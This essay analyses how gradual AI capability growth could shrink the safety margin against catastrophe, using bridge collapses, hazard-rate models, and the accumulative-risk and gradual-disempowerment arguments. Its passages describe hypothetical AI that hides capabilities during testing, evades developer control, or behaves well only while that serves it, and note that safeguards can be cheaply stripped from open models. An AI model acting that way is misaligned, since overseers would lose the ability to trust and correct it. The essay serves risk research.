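# How gradual gains in AI capability affect the safety margin against catastrophe

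## What a safety margin is and how it can shrink

The safety margin is the gap between the harm that AI systems could cause and the harm that safeguards, institutions and physical limits can prevent or absorb. It depends most on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models to write, program, do research and operate other software, and they keep replacing them with more capable ones. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it, and institutions include regulators and hospitals. A physical limit might be the laboratory and practical skill that someone still needs to make a pathogen, even with advice from an AI.

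Gradual gains in AI capability could lead to disaster even without the sudden leap often found in popular accounts, where one system far outstrips the rest. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, and protection improves more slowly than the danger grows, the safety margin shrinks a little at a time until an ordinary accident or attack exceeds it. This worry is hard to confirm or dismiss because nobody can measure the margin directly. Bridge engineers also work with safety margins, but they can measure most of the quantities involved.

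### Margins in bridges

An engineer who expects a bridge to carry a certain load designs it to carry several times as much. The ratio between the two is the factor of safety. According to Structure magazine, the Brooklyn Bridge has a factor of safety of 6 for the cables and 2½ for the towers. During construction, the engineers discovered defective wire in the main cables that they could not remove. Wire Rope News' *Brooklyn Bridge* recounts how the chief engineer, Washington Roebling, had extra wire added and told the trustees that a margin of "at least five times" remained. He thought that perfectly safe, "provided nothing further takes place". The condition matters because any margin used up by one unexpected problem is unavailable for the next.

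The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh lost its safety margin as its steel corroded. On January 28, 2022, it fell about 100 feet into a park, and four people were injured. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Maintenance and Oversight Failures Led to 2022 Pittsburgh Bridge Collapse* (2024), water and debris had collected on the steel for years and corroded a plate near the foot of the southwest leg until it gave way. Inspection reports had recommended repairs for more than 15 years, but the city left many of them undone.

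The load had also grown, because the asphalt on the deck was nearly twice as thick as the 3 inches in the design. The NTSB found that the engineers who calculated a weight limit in 2014 made three errors. They assumed 3 inches of asphalt. They used a buckling factor that was right only for legs with working cross-braces, which these legs no longer had. They also averaged the metal lost around holes in the legs over each leg's whole length. Their calculation produced a limit of 26 tons. With all three errors corrected, the limit would have been under 3 tons, and the rules would have required the city to close the bridge.

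Of these causes, corrosion mattered most because it used up the margin. The NTSB concluded that without corrosion, the legs would have carried legal traffic even under 6 inches of asphalt. The corroded leg could not carry that traffic even under 3 inches. The asphalt made matters worse, and the bad calculation kept the bridge open. At the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, the causes came in a different order. The NTSB found that a design error had left the plates joining the beams too weak from the start. Later modifications added weight, and the bridge collapsed under the combined load when traffic and construction added more that day.

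### The same three causes in AI

A bridge's safety margin shrinks when the load grows, when the structure weakens, or when people misjudge either one. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign in connection with their duties under the European Union's AI Act, requires signatories to leave a safety margin for similar reasons when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, for protections that someone circumvents or switches off, and for assessments that miss some of what the model can do.

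For AI, the load depends on what a model can do, how widely people use it, and what permissions they give it. Each of these can rise without the others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that the same model can have different implications depending on what it may do unsupervised and which systems it can reach. A company that connects an existing model to the controls of a power grid adds load without training a new one. Load also grows as capabilities spread. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, stay about six months behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that first appears in a company's closed model therefore tends to become available later without that company's safeguards.

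Protection can weaken even when capability does not increase. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that removing the safeguards from an open model by further training costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing such models, hosts about 15,000 that users have altered in this way. Newer models may also have weaker built-in protection. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported gradually declining safety scores among newly released models in cyber offense, persuasion and manipulation, and collusion. The laboratory's ideal is for safety and capability to rise equally, along a 45-degree line on a graph. However, its scores cover only the models themselves, and defenses outside the models could have improved over the same period.

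Measurement works differently from the other two, because uncertainty reduces the margin people can count on without making the bridge weaker. If an engineer knows that a beam can hold 100 tons, give or take 10, people can rely on 90. If the error is 40, they can rely on only 60, even though the beam is the same. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that uncertain evaluation can weaken control of AI without any gain in capability, for instance when nobody has tested a safeguard with the tools and permissions that the deployed system has. Biological and chemical weapons are a current example. Casper notes that there is less open research on them than on hacking, and that nobody knows how much current models would help someone who drew out the models' full ability.

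It is tempting to put all this into one equation, and Sienicki and Sienicki do so, with warnings attached. They define a capability-control gap,

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

where $C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for what AI systems can consequentially do at time $t$ and $C_{\text{control}}$ for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. If $C_{\text{AI}}$ grows faster than $C_{\text{control}}$, the gap widens. The safety margin is roughly this gap with its sign reversed, plus society's capacity to absorb harm, which they treat separately.

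The two quantities have no common unit, so subtracting one from the other is only shorthand. Even with a common unit, knowing whether the gap is widening or narrowing would not show whether protection is adequate. A single figure can also hide a missing defense. Excellent defenses against hacking do nothing about an unguarded route to a biological weapon, yet an average of the two might look adequate. The engineers at Fern Hollow made this mistake when they averaged the missing metal over the whole leg.

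### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

How much margin is left depends on which disaster people have in mind, and definitions differ enormously. California enacted a numerical one in September 2025. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

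- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes information that people could find in much the same form somewhere other than such a model. This part of the definition therefore covers only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists.

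Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center used the same thresholds in a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine that a disaster has happened and work back to its causes. Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that they defined a major AI-enabled terrorism incident as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because frontier AI laws use those figures.

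*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets a much higher bar than California does. It defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like democratic norms. The death threshold is 20,000 times California's, and the financial threshold is 100 times as high. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property could be a catastrophe under California's definition but would fall far short of one in the survey, so two people who give different odds of an "AI catastrophe" may only be using different definitions.

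An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity cannot recover. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three forms: human extinction; a collapse of civilization that permanently destroys the capacity to rebuild a viable future; and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic way to regain it, even if they continue to live in comfort. An accident that kills 51 people can meet the Californian definition but fall far short of all three. Disempowerment might also come about through thousands of small transfers of authority, none of them an incident, in which case a definition based on a single incident would not cover it.

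### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

A bridge with a thin safety margin falls only when a heavy enough load arrives, but the thinner the margin, the more loads are heavy enough. The hazard rate expresses this risk as a probability. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) defines it as the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

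Hazards add up over time, and their sum over a period is the cumulative hazard, $H$. The probability that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

If the hazard is 1 percent a month, then over a year $H$ is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and $P$ is $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent. $P$ is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe can strike in a later month only if the world has survived the earlier ones. At the same monthly rate, $P$ reaches 45 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten. Even a constant hazard makes a catastrophe likely over a long enough period.

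A rising hazard rate can give the same annual probability of catastrophe as a constant one. Suppose the rate climbs evenly from zero at the start of January to 2 percent a month at the end of December. The cumulative hazard is 0.12 and the year's probability of catastrophe is 11 percent, the same as with a constant rate of 1 percent a month, but the next year begins at double that rate. If the rate then stays at 2 percent, the probability of a catastrophe in the second year is 21 percent.

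The figure of 1 percent a month is an illustration, and nobody has measured the true one, but it does appear in a policy proposal. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the example of a rule requiring each frontier AI company to incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. Three companies at that limit would together produce a cumulative hazard of 0.36 in a year, or a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. The group calls the threshold enormously high and compares it with the standard in aviation, where US regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A risk of 1 percent spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month is about 14,000 times the aviation limit.

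Such numbers can be improved by lowering the hazard rate or by making the event less terrible when it happens. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that all of AI risk management consists of reducing how often very bad incidents can happen and making them more endurable. How much slowing development would lower the total risk depends on whether danger accumulates with time spent at a given capability (state hazard) or with each advance to a stronger system (step hazard).

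### Three meanings of "gradual"

People who call AI risk gradual may mean that capability improves in small steps, that the danger grows in small steps, or that the harm arrives in small steps. One of these can be gradual while another is sudden. At Fern Hollow, the corrosion was slow and the danger presumably rose slowly too, but the harm came all at once. Smooth progress in AI therefore does not guarantee that harm will start small and leave time to react, especially if a system that depends on AI is near a tipping point, a value beyond which it moves quickly to a different state and does not easily return.

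Danger can also change independently of capability. When a company publishes a model's weights, the model's abilities stay the same, but the number of people who can use them without safeguards jumps. Capability could also climb for years without increasing the danger, if protection kept up. Harm that arrives gradually, as in the slow route to disempowerment, poses a different problem because no single day's loss may be large enough to make anyone stop.

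Keeping these meanings apart also shows that the absence of a catastrophe so far offers little reassurance. The probability of a year without one is 89 percent if the hazard is 1 percent a month and 100 percent if the hazard is zero, so a quiet year barely helps to tell the two cases apart.

### Where evidence can come from

Older high-risk industries learned their safety margins from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' plans for managing severe risks, gives several reasons why this may not work for AI. Some harms could be global or irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from the first case. Capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist. Advanced systems might hide their capabilities during testing, and competition pushes companies to put speed first.

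Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. They can use arguments and mathematical models to work out what follows if capability outruns protection, but not to show that this is happening. Controlled experiments can isolate one mechanism, though the conditions may be unlike real use. Trend data cover only what people have found ways to measure, which is more often capability than protection. Companies publish capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards, but usually judge for themselves whether a model has reached one. Near misses, events that did little damage but could have done much more, show which barriers failed in practice, though their outcomes depend heavily on luck and many may go unreported. Only forecasters estimate the probability of catastrophe itself, and they have no track record of predicting one because it would be unprecedented.

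## Arguments that small harms and losses of control add up

Accounts of existential catastrophe from AI have usually centered on a single event. In a well-known thought experiment, someone gives a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI kills everyone, both to prevent people from switching it off and to turn their bodies into paperclips. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly holds that such a catastrophe has to be "the decisive moment of human history".

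Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this view the decisive hypothesis and defends an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis. It holds that many smaller disruptions caused by AI could wear down society's ability to recover from shocks until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Similarly, corrosion weakened the Fern Hollow Bridge until it collapsed under a load that a sound bridge would have carried.

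Kasirzadeh argues that some of AI's social risks, such as discrimination, misinformation, surveillance and job losses, could lead to existential catastrophe, much as individually trivial greenhouse gas emissions can together change the climate irreversibly. If she is right, researchers have been wrong to separate social risks from existential risk. They usually treat social risks as local and recoverable, and associate existential risk with future superintelligence. In a 2023 interview with CNN, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his own worries from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

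### Four stages and a perfect storm

Her account of how this would happen comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. It has four stages, which a power grid can illustrate. A power station fails (perturbation). The failure affects other stations because the grid connects them (propagation). They take on its load, overload and fail in turn (amplification). Past some point, the whole grid loses power (transition).

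With AI, the perturbation might be a bug in one model, which spreads to other systems that use the model's output. Errors grow as each system builds on flawed information from the last, or as a disturbance travels around a loop and returns stronger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) makes a related point using an older theory of industrial accidents, which holds that minor failures in a complex and tightly connected system can combine into a catastrophe even when each component seems to work as intended. Kasirzadeh's argument depends mostly on the fourth stage, the transition to a different state. Without it, the first three stages describe a society that has a lot of trouble but survives it.

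She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". AI assistants and agents run much of daily life, and the letters stand for problems that have been growing for years:

- Manipulation: AI systems tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it to the person's reactions, and fakes are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals link hacked household devices into networks that attack power and communications. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can no longer easily tell whether a document or a friend's message is real.
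- Surveillance and erosion of Trust: democracies adopt the monitoring methods of authoritarian states, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching.
- Economic destabilization: automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of global wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
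- Rights infringement: constant data collection destroys privacy and enables discriminatory profiling.

The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack that hits critical power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already unstable, crash, and riots follow. Efforts to restore order falter because years of disinformation have divided people so deeply. AI systems in hospitals and communications networks also begin to fail. Governments struggling at home cannot organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

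The scenario would illustrate the hypothesis better with a smaller trigger. The hypothesis is that a modest shock can bring down a weakened society, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. To isolate the effect of the accumulated damage, we can imagine the same attack on a world with stable markets, trusted news and cooperative governments. That world would probably recover faster, but it is harder to accept that the weakened world would never recover.

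### Institutions that no longer need people

Humanity could also lose control of its future without a triggering event, and perhaps without anything that people would recognize as a disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People control them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human labor and thinking to function, so they cannot neglect people too badly for too long. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI supplied the labor and thinking, the dependence would end. Deliberate control would weaken too, since a strike puts little pressure on an employer who does not need the strikers.

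People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make what people want. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of US GDP, and labor's share of GDP stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to jobs the machines could not do. An AI that did nearly all mental work better than people would leave few such jobs. Wages would dwindle, and without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, households' influence over what companies produce would dwindle too.

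The early stages might look like success. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones. Human skills could also start to decline early, because workers and companies have little reason to invest in an ability they expect AI to acquire soon. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which is mainly about AI distorting the beliefs and choices of individual users, adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone.

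Culture has had a similar safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas and customs to organisms that live on human hosts, some helpful and some parasitic. Even a harmful ideology needed living people to hold and spread it, so the most destructive ones tended to disappear with the communities that adopted them. If AI systems create, select and spread much of culture, an idea could thrive among them no matter how badly it served people.

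Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the stories entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but the persona lasted partly because models could reproduce it easily.

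Finally, states have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which helped bring about public education and wider political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue, as evidence that governments can act more independently of their citizens when they need them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Even dictators have relied on police and soldiers who could refuse an order, but an automated security force might never refuse and could stop a protest before it grew. Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws meant, and officials would need more AI to review the decisions.

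The comparison with oil is suggestive but limited. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that grew out of a state's dependence on its people may outlast that dependence. But Norway, like every other country so far, still needs its people to work.

### How each loss speeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems can do damage as easily as they can protect people from one system's failures. A government can regulate a harmful industry, but the industry can also influence the government. Tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to shape both government policy and public attitudes. An AI industry that had replaced most workers would have far more wealth to use in this way, and the friendlier laws and attitudes that resulted would let it replace workers faster.

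Remedies can also move the problem from one system to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People keep their purchasing power, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If they strengthen democracy to keep control of the state, policy becomes more exposed to AI's influence on culture. If the state regulates culture to prevent that, it gains power over how its citizens understand the world. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) likens this to a shell game, because the hard part of the problem is always in a system other than the one being discussed.

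This could happen even if no AI schemes or disobeys. Each system could do what its owner asked while their combined effect moved further from what people wanted. Competition adds pressure to hand control to AI, because companies and countries that keep humans in charge may fall behind those that do not.

### Collapse, or prosperity without control

The two accounts begin similarly, but Kasirzadeh's ends in collapse, while Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible endings. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy because AI systems outbid them or because the economy stops maintaining what humans need. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than they are today but no longer control the direction of society. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more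 vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them. They consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward its own ends.

The same measure can therefore reduce the risk of collapse and increase the risk of disempowerment. A city that automated its power grid, hospitals and emergency services might recover from shocks faster, which would make the collapse Kasirzadeh describes less likely, but it would also need its residents less. Probability is also harder to apply to disempowerment. A collapse happens at a particular time, so one can at least speak of its hazard rate, but humanity may lose control too gradually for anyone to say when it happened.

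Both endings already had names in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which divided existential catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A collapse would be a crunch if the survivors never regained modern technology. In a whimper, an advanced civilization arises but gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything people value. Bostrom was thinking of a distant future in which evolution favors whoever spends everything on colonizing more of space. But he thought near-term choices might put humanity on such a path, and that the process could be impossible to stop once it had begun.

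In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano applied a similar idea to machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a man to vote for a candidate, but much less well for goals like helping him decide whether he should. In his scenario, as AI grows more powerful, institutions get better at pursuing measurable stand-ins for what people want. Police reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors own ever more on paper while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having an effect. People correct the stand-ins for a while, until the systems become too complex for human reasoning to fix.

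Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", but he thought it could end in sudden catastrophe. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only as long as that serves them. Once society could no longer recover from many of them failing together, they would have less reason to behave. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then start a cascade of failures. In this version, slow loss of control removes the safety margin and a shock then triggers the catastrophe, which is close to what Kasirzadeh later proposed. Christiano also noted that if people are good at catching small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger.

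### Whether a collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh considers two objections to her hypothesis. One is that civilizations have collapsed before, and humanity has survived and rebuilt. She replies that no earlier civilization was as interconnected as today's, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and daily life around the world.

The reply shows that a shock can now spread everywhere, but not that the damage would last. The world recovered from COVID-19, and the connections that spread the virus also spread vaccines. The strongest argument that it would last is that a global collapse would leave no unaffected region to help the others. Bostrom adds that modern civilization may have used up the easily accessible resources that a primitive society would need to rebuild. Even so, he judged crunches much less likely than bangs. Kasirzadeh also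 mentions a weaker version of her claim, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe but not an existential one, and the objection does little to undermine it.

The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms, which would make the hypothesis useless in practice. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and that simpler models, like the paperclip machine, only hide it. She proposes a network of bodies that monitor individual sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they watch for risks to the whole banking system. The proposal is sensible, but these bodies would need to know which thresholds to watch for, and she leaves setting them to later work. For now, the hypothesis is more useful for deciding where to look for risks than for estimating how much safety margin remains.

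### Who would lose control

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises a different objection to gradual disempowerment, based on ownership. It accepts that wages could vanish but points out that someone would still own the machines, and by default the owners are people. They would receive the income that once went to workers, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. On this view, the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few humans. If developers had learned to make AI truthful and loyal, superhuman AI advisers would warn the leaders of a few governments and companies that they were about to lose control, and those leaders would have strong reason to cooperate to prevent it.

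Kulveit and colleagues answer with the example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite owning the land. But the entrepreneurs were also human, so the example shows only that owners can lose their position, not that AI would take it. The objection therefore holds against the claim that all humans would lose control, unless AI systems also fail to act in their owners' interests. It is much less reassuring for people without capital, who would lose wages, bargaining power and political influence whether an oligarchy or AI systems ended up in charge.

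*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a slow problem leaves people time to understand it better and then respond with AI's help. Sienicki and Sienicki lend this some support by arguing that people routinely hand over decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take back authority, so depending on AI does not by itself disempower them.

The essay tries to make the strongest case for disempowerment, and its scenario suggests why people might wait too long to act. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People who give their AI systems more autonomy get ahead of others and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Many of them prefer AI products that play down the long-term danger, so companies supply those products. A minority still buys truthful AI and issues warnings, but others dismiss the warnings as attacks on their status.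 The essay describes this version of the case as more convincing than expected.

### Resistance and adaptation

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that reinforces the danger and ignore feedback that would slow it. They depict a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible because people have resisted disruptive technology before. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and unions in creative industries have gone on strike for rules on its use. The workers whom AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing.

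Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so each might absorb or restrain AI differently from the United States. People can also react to AI's expected effects before they occur. He coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of transformative AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. People frightened by a prediction of disempowerment could then prevent it from coming true.

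Some of this criticism is too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries, and she argues that society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as disruptions pile up, which assumes that the capacity exists. Her 2040 scenario includes riots and wars. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, regulation and revolution, and explain why AI might weaken each of them. But it is fair to complain that resistance either fails or makes things worse in both accounts, and that they include little about the conditions in which it would succeed.

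A defender's best reply is that resistance works when the people resisting have leverage. Striking writers can win concessions because studios need scripts, and an army can topple a dictator because he depends on soldiers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI will remove such dependence, past resistance succeeded through a power that people are about to lose. Even when people had that power, resistance often failed, and Jedlička grants that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. The disagreement is then largely about whether a serious backlash will arrive while employers and governments still need the people taking part in it. Christiano also expected a backlash, but a poorly aimed one, and he thought that countries that seriously slowed AI down would rapidly fall behind.

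Jedlička's critique gives good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but much less reason to doubt that it could happen. A violent struggle over AI could weaken institutions in just the way Kasirzadeh describes, or trigger the catastrophe. Jedlička himself expects a more volatile future, allows that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and notes that a failed revolt can entrench whatever it opposed. He presents his mechanisms to widen the range of scenarios, and does not offer a model to predict which one will happen.

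### Why a plausible path is not a probability

Each step toward catastrophe in a scenario can make sense given the one before, but the full sequence may still be unlikely. If a story has five steps and each has a 70 percent chance of following from the last, the whole story has a 17 percent chance. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to believe but less likely to come true exactly as told. Christiano conceded that any precise vision of catastrophe will be highly unlikely. However, many routes may lead to the same ending, and disproving one doesn't rule out the rest. Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias", which leads people to overrate dramatic possibilities and underrate dull ones. This bias could make blackouts on three continents seem likelier than a slow loss of bargaining power.

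The probabilities given in these arguments are personal judgments. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a chance of about 50 percent that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and goes extinct as a result. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers the case where AI does what its developers intend but all humans are still disempowered. It contains a guess that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its developers intend. The two estimates cover somewhat different outcomes, and the arguments don't show which is closer to the truth.

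Better estimates would require measurements that hardly anyone is making. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers have yet to model how the feedback between harms changes over time and check those models against historical data. According to Chin, AI companies' capability assessments typically focus on weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how well democratic processes still influence outcomes. Such figures could help test their central claim that institutions stay loyal to citizens because they depend on them. If governments came to rely on AI for most of their revenue and still responded to their citizens as before, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

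## Models of risk that builds up over time

The simplest model of a shrinking safety margin takes three numbers: today's hazard rate, how fast it would grow without protection, and how fast protection reduces it.

### Two growth rates

Suppose the hazard starts at 0.2 percent a month and would double every 6 months if nobody did anything about it. Suppose also that safety work keeps halving the hazard at some regular interval. All these numbers are invented. The probability of a catastrophe then depends on that interval as follows:

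| Protection halves the hazard | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Every 8 months | 2.8% | 28% | 88% |
| Every 6 months | 2.4% | 11% | 21% |
| Every 4 months | 1.7% | 3.3% | 3.4% |

Halving every 6 months exactly cancels the growth. The rate stays at 0.2 percent, so the cumulative hazard over five years is 60 × 0.002 = 0.12, which gives 11 percent. If halving takes 8 months, the hazard still grows, but it doubles only every 24 months, because 1/6 − 1/8 = 1/24. The cumulative hazard over five years is then

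$$H = 0.002 \times \frac{24}{\ln 2} \times \left(2^{60/24} - 1\right) \approx 0.32,$$

or a 28 percent chance of catastrophe.

After one year, the probability of catastrophe differs by less than half a percentage point between the 6-month and 8-month cases, so nobody living through that year could tell which case they were in. After ten years, the probability is 21 percent in the 6-month case and 88 percent in the 8-month case. The initial hazard matters less than the gap between the two growth rates. If the initial hazard in the 8-month case were ten times lower, it would still reach 0.2 percent a month in less than seven years.

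The bottom row, where protection grows faster than the danger, is the only one where the total risk stays below a limit (about 3.4 percent) however long people wait.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

Whether slower development would help depends on where the danger comes from. Nick Bostrom distinguished state hazard from step hazard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard grows with time because a system in use could act against its developers' intentions on any day. Step hazard comes with each advance because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. Gan compares the two to the dangers of climbing a mountain. Cold and thin air threaten climbers every day they spend near the summit, while the risk of a fall depends on the distance climbed, not how many days it takes.

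Suppose a company plans six new models. Each model adds a step hazard of 2 percent, and keeping the company's models in use adds a state hazard of 0.5 percent a month. If the company finishes a model every month, the plan takes 6 months, and the cumulative hazard is 0.12 from the steps plus 0.03 from the time, which gives a 14 percent chance of catastrophe. If each model takes three months, the plan takes 18 months. The steps still contribute 0.12, but the time contributes 0.09, and the chance rises to 19 percent.

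More generally, if $F$ is capability and $v$ is the speed at which it grows, the cumulative hazard without any protection is

$$H = \int \frac{h(F)}{v(F)}\,dF + \int k(F)\,dF,$$

where $h$ is the state hazard per month at each level of capability and $k$ is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Speed appears only in the first term. A slower developer spends more months at each level and takes the same steps.

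A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues, and developers still face the remaining steps when the pause ends. Only a permanent stop would avoid those steps. Slowing down therefore reduces total risk only if people use the extra time to improve protection, or if steps are safer when developers take them slowly.

### Whether faster growth lowers total risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this reasoning to technology as a whole. In its first model, all the hazard is state hazard and depends only on the level of technology. Catastrophe is inevitable however fast technology grows, unless the hazard falls toward zero fast enough. If it does, faster growth lowers the total risk because civilization spends less time at each dangerous level.

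This holds even if the next levels are more dangerous than the current one. People living through an acceleration would see the hazard rise sooner and might conclude that their chances had worsened, but they would leave the dangerous period sooner. Permanent stagnation would be fatal because the hazard would never fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 state. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would go through the century's nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were replayed enough times, a catastrophe would presumably happen.

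They hope that the hazard will fall because people become willing to give up more for safety as they get richer. An extra dollar of consumption matters less to richer people, and their lives are worth more to them. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar one that economists have described for pollution. In their model, the hazard falls fast enough to make long-term survival possible only if doubling people's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half.

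In one example of the curve, the hazard is now 0.1 percent a year and peaks in about 25 years, which gives humanity about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The answer is less clear for step hazard, which they call transition risk. They make the hazard rate proportional to speed raised to the power $\zeta$. If $\zeta$ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard per month but halves the number of months, so the total stays the same, as in Bostrom's definition of step hazard. If $\zeta$ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly hazard and doubles the total. If $\zeta$ is ½, doubling the speed reduces the total by about 30 percent. For AI, $\zeta$ could well be above 1, because a developer in a hurry has less time to learn from one model's failures before training the next.

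In a revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In *Strategy* (2026), the business newsletter 2PM quotes the revision's qualification that if hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, the safest growth rate may be finite, though it remains positive as long as there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that caution should be used to direct progress rather than slow it.

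That conclusion doesn't follow for AI in particular. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up all technology equally, so that vaccines advance along with the ability to engineer pathogens. They point out that it doesn't cover speeding up some technologies without the others. They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as $1/(1+t)^2$, however fast technology grows. If technology grows like $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the cumulative hazard is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows like $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the cumulative hazard has no limit and catastrophe is certain.

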